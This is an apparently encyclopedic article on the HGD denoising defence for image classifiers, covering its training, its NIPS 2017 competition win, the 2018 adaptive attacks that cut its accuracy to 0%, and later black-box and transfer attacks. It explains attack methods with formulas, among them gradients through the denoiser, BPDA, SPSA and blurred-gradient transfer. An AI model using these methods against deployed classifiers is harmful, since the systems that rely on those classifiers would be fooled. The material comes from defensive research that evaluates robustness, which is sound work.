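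The pixel loss has no middle term, so it weights all pixels alike. HGD weights each error by how sensitive the classifier is to it, so training most strongly corrects the errors the classifier would amplify most.

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) describes the trained denoiser as differentiable and deterministic, so an attacker who has a copy can backpropagate through it.

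### Training images and procedure

Liao and colleagues took 30,000 photographs from the ImageNet training set, 30 from each of the 1,000 classes, and made seven adversarial versions of each photograph. They made three by running FGSM separately on Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-50 v2, and a fourth by running it on all three classifiers together. For the last three, they ran iterated FGSM on all three together, with two, four and eight steps.

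This produced 210,000 adversarial images. They drew ε for each at random from the whole numbers from 1 to 16, so the denoiser was trained on both weak and strong perturbations. They made 70,000 validation images in the same way from another 10,000 photographs.

The team trained the denoisers with Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, on six graphics processors. Each update used 60 images, so one pass through the data took 3,500 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 0.001 and fell to 0.0001 once the training loss levelled off. They trained for 20 to 30 passes and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

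HGD needs much less training than ensemble adversarial training. It processed at most 6.3 million images, counting repeats. Liao and colleagues estimated that the adversarially trained Inception v3 took about 200 passes through 1.2 million photographs, or 240 million images. They concluded that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to classify and resist attacks at the same time. But the 6.3 million excludes the earlier training of the classifier HGD starts with, which has already learned from the full ImageNet training set.

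Both oblivious attacks in the main test set were among the seven attack settings used in training, so the denoiser had already been trained on these kinds of perturbation, though not on the test photographs. The transfer attacks used the same two methods on a classifier that had played no part in training.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that how well HGD denoises depends on how well its training set represents the attacks it will face. They suggest adding other kinds of attack to the training set, or generating new attacks during training.

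### How the goals of TD and HGD differ

Total denoising trains a denoiser to make the denoised image equal to the clean one, x̂ = x, while HGD trains it to make the classifier respond to both images in the same way, f_l(x̂) = f_l(x).

Perfect total denoising would also achieve HGD's goal, because identical images produce identical features in any classifier. The reverse is not true, as the example with half the pixels reversed shows. Achieving FGD's goal likewise achieves LGD's, because images with the same topmost convolutional features have the same logits, but images with the same logits can have different features. LGD's goal is therefore less demanding than FGD's or total denoising's, and achieving it is still enough to recover the label that the classifier gives to the clean image.

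In practice, a denoiser leaves some error, and the loss determines whether training minimises that error in pixels or in logits. A small pixel error can produce a large logit error if it points in the same direction as the adversarial perturbation. A small logit error is much less likely to change the label, which depends only on which logit is highest. If LGD brings every logit to within less than half the gap between the top two clean logits from its own clean value, the label cannot change. The pixel loss gives no comparable guarantee unless the developer also knows how much the classifier can amplify the remaining error.

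A classifier's features are a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed this out in 2014, noting that a network can assign two almost indistinguishable images to entirely different classes. This sensitivity is useful for HGD because the loss has to measure how much the classifier's response has changed, whether or not a person can see the difference.

HGD also addresses the weakness Gu and Rigazio suspected in their autoencoder, because HGD's denoiser gets information about the classification task through the gradients. However, it gets this information only for the perturbations in its training set.

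A clear advantage of total denoising is that a restored photograph would be useful to any classifier and to a person looking at it. HGD is trained using a single classifier, and its loss does not require the output to look like a clean photograph.

### HGD as an anti-adversarial transformer

When Liao and colleagues measured E_l, LGD's output had a larger error in the pixels than the adversarial images it was meant to clean. At the final layer, though, its error was much smaller than that of the adversarial images or the pixel guided denoiser's output, and close to the level for Gaussian noise.

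To see what each denoiser was doing, they plotted the perturbation it subtracted, dx̂, against the perturbation the attacker had added, dx*, and fitted a straight line dx̂ = k·dx*. If r is the part of the subtraction that the line does not explain, the error left in the denoised image is

$$\hat{x} - x = (1-k)\,dx^{*} - r$$

Perfect total denoising requires k = 1 and r = 0. The pixel guided denoiser had a slope k below 1, so part of the attacker's perturbation remained and still pointed in the harmful direction. Doubling the denoiser's output brought k close to 1, which implies the original slope was around one half.

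LGD's slope k was above 1, so it subtracted more than the attacker had added. This makes (1 − k) negative and leaves a component in the opposite direction to the attack. The points were also widely scattered around the line, so r was large. Liao and colleagues attribute the high pixel noise to this scatter.

They conclude that HGD protects the classifier in two ways. It removes some of the adversarial perturbation, as the strong correlation between dx̂ and dx* shows. They believe it also adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify correctly. They therefore call HGD an "anti-adversarial transformer", because it helps the classifier without necessarily making the image cleaner.

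Earlier work on image generation suggests that this kind of loss will produce noisy output. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained networks to reconstruct images in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They explain that matching features alone tends to produce fine-grained artefacts, because many unnatural images have the same features as a natural one. They added a loss that penalised unnatural-looking output and a pixel loss that stabilised training. HGD uses neither, so its loss barely penalises noise that does not affect the chosen features.

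Dosovitskiy and Brox also found the same mismatch between restoring pixels and preserving what a classifier needs, though their experiment did not involve adversarial examples. Autoencoders trained with a pixel loss had a reconstruction error of about 15%, compared with 20–22% for those trained with the combined losses. But simple classifiers trained on the autoencoders' compressed codes reached only 35–36% accuracy when the codes came from pixel-loss training, compared with 50–52% when they came from combined-loss training.

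The slope above 1 is harder to explain. In the linear example, a slope of 1.2 on every pixel would shift the score by −0.6, which LGD's loss would penalise as heavily as a shift of +0.6. The image with half its pixels reversed has an average slope of exactly 1. In a real classifier, the final logits end up close to the clean ones, so the scattered part r or the network's nonlinearity must compensate for much of the overshoot.

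It is also unclear how much of r is favourable and how much is harmless. Some of it may push the classifier towards the correct class, as Liao and colleagues propose, and some may lie in the many directions to which the classifier hardly responds, where the loss does nothing to remove it. Liao and colleagues found that the pixel guided denoiser remained well behind LGD even after they corrected its slope, so the slope alone cannot explain LGD's advantage. They did not test r separately, for example by subtracting only r from the adversarial images and measuring whether accuracy rose.

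## The first HGD results and the NIPS 2017 competition

Liao and colleagues tested HGD on the same 10,000 photographs as the pixel guided denoiser, with the same oblivious attacks on Inception v3 and transfer attacks from Inception v4. They also tested Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training and no denoiser. As before, each accuracy figure for an attack averages the FGSM and iterated results.

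| Defence | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Transfer, ε = 4 | Transfer, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Pixel guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| LGD | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| FGD | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
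| CGD | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The comparison between LGD and the pixel guided denoiser is the most informative because the two differ only in their loss. Under oblivious attacks at ε = 16, switching the loss from pixels to logits raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2%. On clean images, LGD's accuracy was only half a point below the unprotected classifier's.

The averages combine attacks on which LGD performed differently. At ε = 16, LGD was 74.2% accurate on the oblivious FGSM images but only 64.1% accurate on the iterated ones. The adversarially trained classifier scored about 58% on both.

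CGD did best under oblivious attacks but lost 1.8 points of accuracy on clean images. Liao and colleagues call the differences between the three variants insignificant and chose LGD for its balance between clean and robust accuracy. But the gap of almost six points between CGD and FGD at ε = 16 is too large to be sampling error on 10,000 photographs.

CGD also did better on the oblivious FGSM images (76.2% at ε = 4 and 75.8% at ε = 16) than on clean ones (74.9%), which would be odd if it only removed perturbations. Label leaking could explain this, or CGD may damage clean images because it was trained only on adversarial ones.

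### How fair was the comparison with adversarial training?

The "oblivious" images were aimed at the ordinary Inception v3, so they were transfer attacks on the adversarially trained version. Liao and colleagues therefore made a new set aimed at the adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy on these images was 71.4% at ε = 4 and 61.7% at ε = 16, slightly higher than on the transferred ones. Tramèr and colleagues had also found that direct attacks did less damage than transferred ones, and they had traced this to gradient masking, so the direct attack here was probably weak.

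An LGD trained for this classifier raised its accuracy on the new images from 61.7% to 72.5% at ε = 16. Under transfer attacks at the same ε, the combination scored 72.1%, almost the same as LGD with the ordinary Inception v3, so adversarial training added little to the denoiser in this test. But the attacker again ignored the denoiser, which made the test easier for the combination than for the adversarially trained classifier alone.

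Liao and colleagues also tried stronger transfer attacks. They used FGSM and an eight-step iterated version of it to compute perturbations on five classifiers together: VGG-16, ResNet-152, Inception v2, Inception v4 and an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. A perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another that the attacker has never seen.

| Defence | FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 16 | Eight-step, ε = 4 | Eight-step, ε = 16 |
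|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 22.8% |
| LGD | 72.8% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 59.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 66.7% | 50.2% | 67.6% | 59.3% |

The supplement describes this as a win for LGD "by a large margin". That is true of FGSM at ε = 16, where LGD led by 20 points. Under the eight-step attack, it led by 1.6 points at ε = 4 and by only 0.1 points at ε = 16, the setting that lowered the unprotected classifier's accuracy the most.

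### Other classifiers and unseen classes

Liao and colleagues tested whether one denoiser could protect several classifiers, which would save developers a lot of work. They placed the LGD trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, a classifier with a different design, and compared it with an LGD trained for the ResNet itself. The attack images came from the main test.

| Denoiser for the ResNet | Clean | Images aimed at Inception v3, ε = 4 | Images aimed at Inception v3, ε = 16 | Images from Inception v4, ε = 4 | Images from Inception v4, ε = 16 |
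|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| LGD trained with Inception v3 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| LGD trained with the ResNet | 78.4% | 76.1% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 74.6% |

The borrowed denoiser did nearly as well as the one built for the ResNet, but lowered clean accuracy by one more point. Liao and colleagues label the images aimed at Inception v3 "white-box", which is misleading here because the FGSM images were generated using Inception v3 alone, so they were transfer attacks on the ResNet.

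The iterated images came from a group of three classifiers that included a ResNet, but the attack was much less effective against the unprotected ResNet, which classified 25.3% of them correctly at ε = 16, than against Inception v3, which classified 4.8% correctly. The experiment shows that a borrowed LGD helps against transferred perturbations. It does not show how well the LGD would handle perturbations designed for the ResNet, because it included no attack computed on the ResNet alone.

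Another experiment suggests that the choice of guiding classifier matters. Liao and colleagues trained two LGDs on the same images, one guided by the ordinary Inception v3 and the other by the adversarially trained version. They then gave each classifier images from its own denoiser and averaged the two sets of logits. The combined accuracy at ε = 16 was 73.4% under oblivious attacks and 75.7% under transfer attacks. Clean accuracy was 78.6%, higher than that of either classifier alone.

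They then sent the output of both denoisers to both classifiers and averaged all four sets of logits. Under oblivious attacks at ε = 4, accuracy was 69.9%, down from 75.6% when the same two classifiers used only the LGD trained with the ordinary Inception v3. The other LGD probably leaves perturbations that its adversarially trained guide can tolerate but the ordinary classifier cannot. If so, a denoiser trained with a fragile classifier may be more widely useful than one trained with a robust classifier.

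Liao and colleagues also tested whether LGD works on classes missing from its training set. They trained a new LGD on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. At ε = 16, it raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7% under oblivious attacks and from 41.7% to 72.2% under transfer attacks. The LGD trained on every class had scored 69.2% and 72.2% on the main test set, so leaving out a quarter of the classes seems to have had little effect on accuracy.

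This fits the idea that LGD learns more about perturbations than about particular objects. But Inception v3 had trained on all 1,000 classes, and LGD learned from its logits for all of them, so the test does not cover objects that are also new to the classifier.

### The competition's rules

All these attacks came from the team that designed the defence. The competition at the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) tested HGD against other people's attacks. Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised the competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests.

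Teams could submit a program as a defence, an untargeted attack or a targeted attack. The organisers ran every attack on every image and then every defence on every resulting image. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the final round on 1 October 2017 had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks.

The organisers gave teams 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 others secret for the final. They split the images into batches of 100 and drew ε for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. After each attack, they clipped the images so that no pixel value had changed by more than ε. Every program had 500 seconds to process a batch.

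A defence earned one point for each image it labelled correctly, and its normalised score was its points divided by the maximum possible. The score is therefore the defence's average accuracy across the attacks, with weak and strong attacks counting equally. The organisers left out any attack that did not process all the images. The published points and scores imply that 145 of the 156 attacks counted.

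### The winning entry

Liao and colleagues entered as part of the team TSAIL. They used FGD, the variant guided by the topmost convolutional features, and trained a separate FGD for each of four classifiers. Two of the classifiers, an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, had gone through ensemble adversarial training. The other two, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, were ordinary networks. The entry averaged the four sets of logits and chose the class with the highest average.

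The training set was broader than in the main experiments. The team processed 15,000 photographs in 14 ways, which gave 210,000 images. One way left the photograph unchanged, and another randomly added 16 to each pixel value or subtracted 16 from it. The other 12 were versions of FGSM and iterated FGSM, most of them computed on seven or eight networks together. Some of these started with a quick attack and moved to longer ones, up to 20 steps, until every network misclassified the image or there were no more attacks to try.

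All the training perturbations used ε = 16, whereas about three quarters of the contest batches would have had a lower limit. The entry's high score suggests that this mismatch did little harm.

The table shows the top five defences and two others that Kurakin and colleagues singled out. The 24th-placed entry had the best worst-case result, and the organisers' baseline was an Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training.

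| Rank | Entry | Normalised score | Accuracy against its worst attack | Median time per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (HGD) | 0.9532 | 11.8% | 51 s |
| 2 | iyswim | 0.9235 | 25.2% | 126 s |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.9148 | 26.7% | 97 s |
| 4 | erko | 0.9120 | 29.2% | 87 s |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.9106 | 6.8% | 129 s |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.8717 | 53.6% | 17 s |
| 56 | Baseline | 0.7729 | 1.9% | 17 s |

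HGD made about 39% fewer errors than the runner-up and ran more than twice as fast. The runner-up made 30 randomly resized and padded versions of each image, ran them through the same kind of network as the baseline, and averaged the predictions, which takes time. HGD was still three times slower than the baseline's single network.

An accuracy of 95% on attacked images looks surprisingly high next to LGD's 76% on clean ImageNet photographs, but the contest's choice of images probably explains the difference. The organisers collected new pictures, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This would favour pictures that such classifiers get right, so contest scores are not comparable with ImageNet accuracy.

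The score also does not show how much the denoisers contributed, because the entry combined them with four classifiers and no score was published for the same classifiers without denoisers. Averaging alone is unlikely to explain the result. In the supplement's experiment with two versions of Inception v3, averaging without denoisers gave 56.6% accuracy under transfer attacks at ε = 16, lower than the adversarially trained version achieved alone.

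### One attack that nearly always worked

Despite its high average accuracy, HGD, the winning entry, had a serious weakness: one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%, lower than the figures for the entries in second, third and fourth place. That attack caused about 13% of HGD's errors in the contest. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a model can achieve high average accuracy but remains vulnerable to an adversary who can find the right examples.

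A real-world attacker could choose whichever method works best, so the worst case matters more for security than the average. The 24th-placed entry did much better than HGD in the worst case.

Some of the contest's attacks differed greatly from those in HGD's training set. *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, by Akiba, describes an entry that trained a neural network to produce adversarial images directly. The network tended to flatten fine textures and add jigsaw-like patterns. The entry came fourth among the untargeted attacks, but first in another participant's analysis that used a method similar to PageRank. Akiba takes this as a sign that the attack was especially effective against the top defences. Liao and colleagues had said that attacks generated by trained networks would be useful additions to HGD's training set.

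The fifth-placed attack, described in toshi-k's *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, used iterated FGSM but smoothed the gradient across neighbouring pixels at each step. The resulting perturbation was smoother than usual and transferred better to other networks. The time limit restricted the attack to 15 steps, and toshi-k notes that more steps or more networks would easily have made it stronger.

### What the attackers could know

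The contest's attackers could not send test images to the defences and study the outputs. They also had no access to the defences' weights, so they could not compute gradients through HGD's denoisers. Teams could test and improve their programs during the three development rounds, but the rules required attacks that would work against unknown classifiers.

However, most teams built on the same public ImageNet classifiers. TSAIL used eight networks to make most of its training images, and used the same eight in its own untargeted attack, which won that track. These eight included all three networks that toshi-k attacked and six of the eight that Akiba's team used. TSAIL had therefore trained HGD on perturbations from many of the networks that its opponents were attacking.

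This overlap also helped the attackers. Two of the four classifiers in the winning entry were public, adversarially trained networks that several teams attacked directly. Some of the contest's attacks were therefore close to oblivious attacks on those two classifiers and transfer attacks on the other two.

Attackers could also guess what kinds of defence they would face. The entrant behind the fourth-placed defence, which smoothed images with a median filter, reports in the chapter by Kurakin and colleagues that teams developed smooth perturbations during the contest. These fooled smoothing defences up to 50–60% of the time. Guessing the type of defence still helps an attacker much less than having a copy of it.

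*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the plan for a follow-up contest, cites the 2017 competition as proof that ensemble adversarial training is an effective defence against transfer attacks. The final scores do not support a claim this strong. A network trained this way had won the first development round, but the baseline trained the same way finished 56th and failed almost completely against its worst attack. The entries in first, second and fourth place used such networks but also processed the input before classifying it.

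The follow-up contest, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, gave attackers more information by letting them query a model up to 1,000 times for each image. Without knowing how the system works, an attacker can use the outputs to adjust a perturbation until the whole system, including any denoiser, misclassifies the image. Neither the 2017 contest nor the experiments by Liao and colleagues tested HGD against this kind of attack.

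The team made its winning entry public in lfz's *Guided-Denoise*, which includes the attacks, training scripts, defence model and network checkpoints. In 2018, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* reported that an attacker with full knowledge of HGD could reduce its accuracy to 0%.

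## Attackers who know about the denoiser (2018)

That attack needed no new technique. HGD's denoiser is deterministic and differentiable, so an attacker who has a copy can treat the denoiser and the classifier as one longer network.

### One network to attack

An adaptive attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the loss after denoising. If x̂ = D(x), the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big)$$

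The last factor shows how each pixel of the denoised image affects the loss. The matrix in front converts this into the effect of each input pixel, which the attacker can change. HGD's training uses almost the same calculation, but to adjust the denoiser's weights instead of the input's pixels.

DUNET's design makes this easier. It predicts a perturbation d(x) and subtracts it, so D(x) = x − d(x) and the gradient splits into two terms:

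$$\nabla_x J = \nabla_{\hat{x}} J - \left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J$$

The first term goes from the denoiser's output to its input without passing through its many layers. The second term accounts for how the denoiser responds to a change in its input. If the denoiser would subtract nearly all of a change, the two terms nearly cancel, and the change barely affects the attacker's next step. Over several steps, the attack builds up changes that the denoiser leaves in place or makes worse. An oblivious attacker lacks the second term, so they cannot tell which changes will survive.

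The budget ε limits how much the attacker changes the input, but not how much the denoiser then changes the image. LGD's outputs were already further from the clean images than the adversarial images were. An adaptive attacker may therefore be able to make the denoiser add a harmful perturbation larger than ε.

### Accuracy falls to zero

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, published a test of this kind in February 2018. The team, from the AI company DeepMind, used 1,000 randomly chosen images for its ImageNet tests and set ε at 2. The attack minimised the margin

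$$m(x)_{y_0} - \max_{j \neq y_0} m(x)_j$$

where m(x)_j is the logit that the whole system gives to class j, and y₀ is the correct class. The margin becomes negative once a wrong class has the highest score. Each attack started from a random point within the budget, ran for up to 100 steps and stopped early if a wrong class led by more than 5. Many of the team's attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

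The team first computed perturbations on the unprotected classifier, as Liao and colleagues had done, and HGD kept 75% accuracy. They then ran projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Liao and colleagues had trained HGD on perturbations with ε from 1 to 16, a range that includes the size used here. HGD failed because the attacker had chosen the pattern of the perturbations to defeat the denoiser as well as the classifier.

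Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini also reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018). They attacked the model that HGD's developers had released, using standard projected gradient descent with ε = 4. They also ran targeted attacks with randomly chosen wrong labels, and the model gave the chosen label every time.

Athalye and Carlini say their limit on the perturbation is stricter than those in the original papers, but Liao and colleagues had already tested HGD at the same limit, ε = 4. LGD had scored 75.2% under oblivious attacks of that size. Those attacks included iterated FGSM, which is closely related to projected gradient descent, so the new attack differed mainly in including the denoiser in its gradient.

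Pixel Deflection, the other defence in their study, took slightly more work to break. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. The replacement step has no useful gradient, so Athalye and Carlini used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute its output, but substitutes a similar differentiable function for the replacement step when computing the gradient. This also reduced accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, with success requiring the randomised defence to give the attacker's chosen label in at least nine runs out of ten.

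Uesato and colleagues note that their result is similar to Gu and Rigazio's from 2014. Gu and Rigazio suspected that their autoencoder had failed because its training did not take the classification task into account. HGD's training does use the classifier, but HGD still failed completely. Training on the classifier's response to a fixed set of perturbations did not protect against new ones computed through the denoiser.

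### Attacks without gradients

To check whether a defence was robust or was only masking its gradients, Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which needs only the system's outputs. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, then moves the image a small distance δ along v in both directions and compares the losses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

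One such estimate is very noisy, so the attack averages many of them, takes a step and clips the result to the budget. For each defence, the table compares accuracy under the original type of attack with accuracy under the attack that Uesato's team chose. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move images towards more probable pixel values. Random resizing and padding was the runner-up's method in the NIPS 2017 competition.

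| Defence | Dataset and ε | Original type of attack | Uesato's attack | Method used by Uesato's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | Projected gradient descent through the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | About 1% | Gradient descent averaged over random draws |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | About 10% | SPSA |
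| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

Only the adversarially trained network remained robust. SPSA fooled it on just 0.2% of images where projected gradient descent had failed, which suggests that the gradient-based attack had missed few adversarial examples.

Uesato and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's measured vulnerability to a particular attack and its true worst-case vulnerability. For HGD under oblivious attacks, the gap was 75 percentage points, the largest in their table. It was zero for projected gradient descent through the whole system, which succeeded on every image. Measuring HGD's weakness therefore takes little compute, and it is practical to train a denoiser on adaptive attacks, as later researchers did. SPSA would be far too slow for such training because it is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks.

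A gradient-free attack could not lower HGD's worst-case accuracy any further, but it can show whether an attacker needs the weights. Testing this with SPSA in its original form takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps in their main experiments. Each estimate runs the system twice, so one image could take about 1.6 million runs. With only 256 estimates per step and up to 300 steps, an undefended ResNet-50 still had 29% accuracy under SPSA at ε = 2, compared with 75% on clean images. They had tuned the attack for reliability, and other methods need fewer runs.

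*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) tested four attacks of this kind, including SPSA, on HGD, JPEG compression and a randomised defence. Its own method starts from the gradient of a different model that the attacker has, and uses the target's outputs to correct it. When the target is HGD, those outputs reflect the denoiser as well as the classifier. In many cases the method raised the success rate by 20–40% over the other three attacks, and it needed fewer queries.

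### The dispute over which attackers matter

Liao and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious. They also argued that real attackers are unlikely to have white-box access, so "defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable". Athalye and Carlini replied that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker in 2017 as a minimum test for defences, and he and Athalye noted that many earlier defences had passed it. They expected any serious attacker to consider that a defence might be in place, and added that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is used and lack only its exact parameters.

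Liao's argument is reasonable for companies that keep their models private. But HGD's developers published their weights, so anyone who uses the released model has to expect white-box attacks. Keeping the weights private would not fully solve the problem, because HGD needs relatively little training and an attacker who guesses the design could train a copy and compute perturbations on it. Neither Liao's experiments nor the two attack papers of 2018 tested this attack.

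The best evidence on Liao's side is the competition, in which HGD achieved 95% average accuracy against other teams' attacks. Uesato and colleagues credit HGD with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and do not know which defence it uses. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on transfer attacks, likewise describes HGD as not robust in the white-box case but robust to the transfer attacks that existed at the time of the competition. However, one of those attacks had reduced HGD's accuracy to 11.8%.

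HGD's protection depends on the attacker not accounting for the denoiser, but Athalye and Carlini go too far in claiming that such oblivious security is useless. If a developer puts a private denoiser in front of a public classifier, some attackers will download the classifier and attack it alone, and HGD would stop many of those attacks.

Athalye and Carlini also said that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones, but they did not test this on HGD. *NATTACK* (2019) gives the claim some general support. It tested a single black-box attack, which queries the target, against 13 defences. The attack succeeded every time against six of them and more than 90% of the time against another five. For attackers who cannot query the system, the competition is evidence against the claim, at least on average.

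The two sides disagreed mainly about which attackers to worry about, since HGD can score 75% against one kind of attack and 0% against another. The 0% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can obtain the model. The oblivious and transfer results matter only when the developer has good reason to think attackers cannot obtain, copy or repeatedly query the defended system.

The later paper *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) put denoising steps inside the classifier. It tested them with adaptive attacks that computed gradients through those steps and ran for up to 2,000 iterations.

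### Reviews that omit the 0% result

At least two reviews from 2025 still repeat the 2017 claims without mentioning the 2018 attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) says that HGD makes a classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. This closely follows the HGD paper's abstract, which uses "white-box" without the qualification in the paper's footnote. The survey cites neither of the 2018 papers whose attacks reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%.

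The survey gives HGD's best performance as 72.2% on ImageNet without stating the attack or the value of ε. This figure was LGD's accuracy under transfer attacks at ε = 16. The survey also lists projected gradient descent (PGD) among the attacks that HGD covers, although Liao and colleagues tested only FGSM and its iterated version. The abbreviation may have caused the mistake, since PGD stands for "pixel guided denoiser" in the HGD paper. Elsewhere, Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers can defeat defences without a formal guarantee, but they do not apply this warning to HGD.

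The other review, Yi Gu's *Robustness of Face Recognition Adversarial Based on Image Denoising* (2025), notes that a denoiser joined to a classifier can become easier to fool. It then states that HGD "effectively addresses this issue", but the 2018 attacks showed that it does not.

Gu supports the claim by reprinting Liao's accuracy figures, which come from oblivious and transfer attacks on ImageNet photographs, not faces. Gu also concludes that the autoencoder and DUNET are especially effective against white-box and black-box attacks, but DUNET's accuracy under the "white-box" attacks in the review's own table was no higher than 20%. Gu acknowledges that the review relies on existing literature and includes no new experiments.

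## HGD against new transfer attacks, other distortions and other classifiers (2018–2026)

Liao and colleagues tested transfer attacks only with FGSM and its iterated version. Later studies kept the denoiser hidden from the attacker but changed the attack, the kind of distortion or the classifier. Some attacked the HGD entry from the 2017 contest. Others trained a new HGD on their own data, so their results also depend on how well they trained it.

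### Averaging the gradient over shifted images

Transfer attacks usually do worse against defended classifiers than against ordinary ones. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), Dong, Pang and colleagues proposed an explanation for this and based an attack on it. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop HGD.

Maps of the image regions that most influenced each classifier's label showed that, in example images, three ordinary ImageNet classifiers relied on similar regions, while four defended systems, including HGD, relied on different ones. A perturbation computed on an ordinary classifier is closely tied to the regions that classifier relies on, so it may have little effect on the regions that matter to a defended system.

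To loosen this tie, the attack maximises the average loss over many shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{\|x^{*}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{*}), y\big)$$

Here T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. The weights w_ij add up to 1 and are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way give 225 copies, and computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. Dong and colleagues therefore assume that a small shift barely changes the gradient. The average then reduces to a single gradient, blurred with a kernel W made from the weights. Combined with FGSM, this gives

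$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

where the star between W and the gradient stands for this blurring. The team used a 15 × 15 kernel because larger ones brought no further gain.

The assumption about the gradient is questionable. Dong and colleagues checked that a classifier's loss changes smoothly and only a little when the image moves by up to 10 pixels. But if shifts had no effect on the loss, the gradient would move with the image. Shifting each gradient back before averaging would then return the original gradient, with no blur. The attack's success may therefore come more from blurring the gradient than from averaging over positions, which was the original motivation.

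Blurring alone could explain why these perturbations survive a denoiser. In an ordinary FGSM perturbation, neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions, which produces a fine grain. After blurring, neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so the perturbation forms broader patches. Liao and colleagues trained HGD on unblurred attacks, so it may not have learned to remove these patches. An entrant in the 2017 contest, toshi-k, had already smoothed gradients in a similar way.

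Dong and colleagues tested the contest's winning HGD entry on 1,000 contest images at ε = 16. They computed perturbations on four ordinary classifiers (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152), separately and together. Besides FGSM, they used two ten-step attacks already known to transfer well. The momentum attack carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. The diverse-inputs attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient. The table gives HGD's failure rate, the share of adversarial images it misclassified.

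| Attack | Computed on | Without shift averaging | With shift averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception v3 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| FGSM | All four classifiers | 4.9% | 29.9% |
| Momentum | Inception v3 | 6.9% | 25.7% |
| Momentum | All four classifiers | 38.6% | 73.3% |
| Diverse inputs | Inception v3 | 9.7% | 38.3% |
| Diverse inputs | All four classifiers | 57.7% | 82.6% |

Shift averaging made every attack more effective, but even without it, the diverse-inputs attack on four classifiers fooled HGD more than half the time.

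HGD also lost its lead over other defences. Against ordinary FGSM computed on all four classifiers, its failure rate of 4.9% was the lowest of eight defences, and the next lowest was 13.4%. Against the strongest attack, all eight had failure rates between 78.0% and 84.8%.

These attackers did not know about the denoiser and never queried it, so the results at ε = 16 support Athalye and Carlini's claim that defences broken by white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. Dong and colleagues did not test the contest's smaller values of ε.

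### Fine grain and coarse patterns

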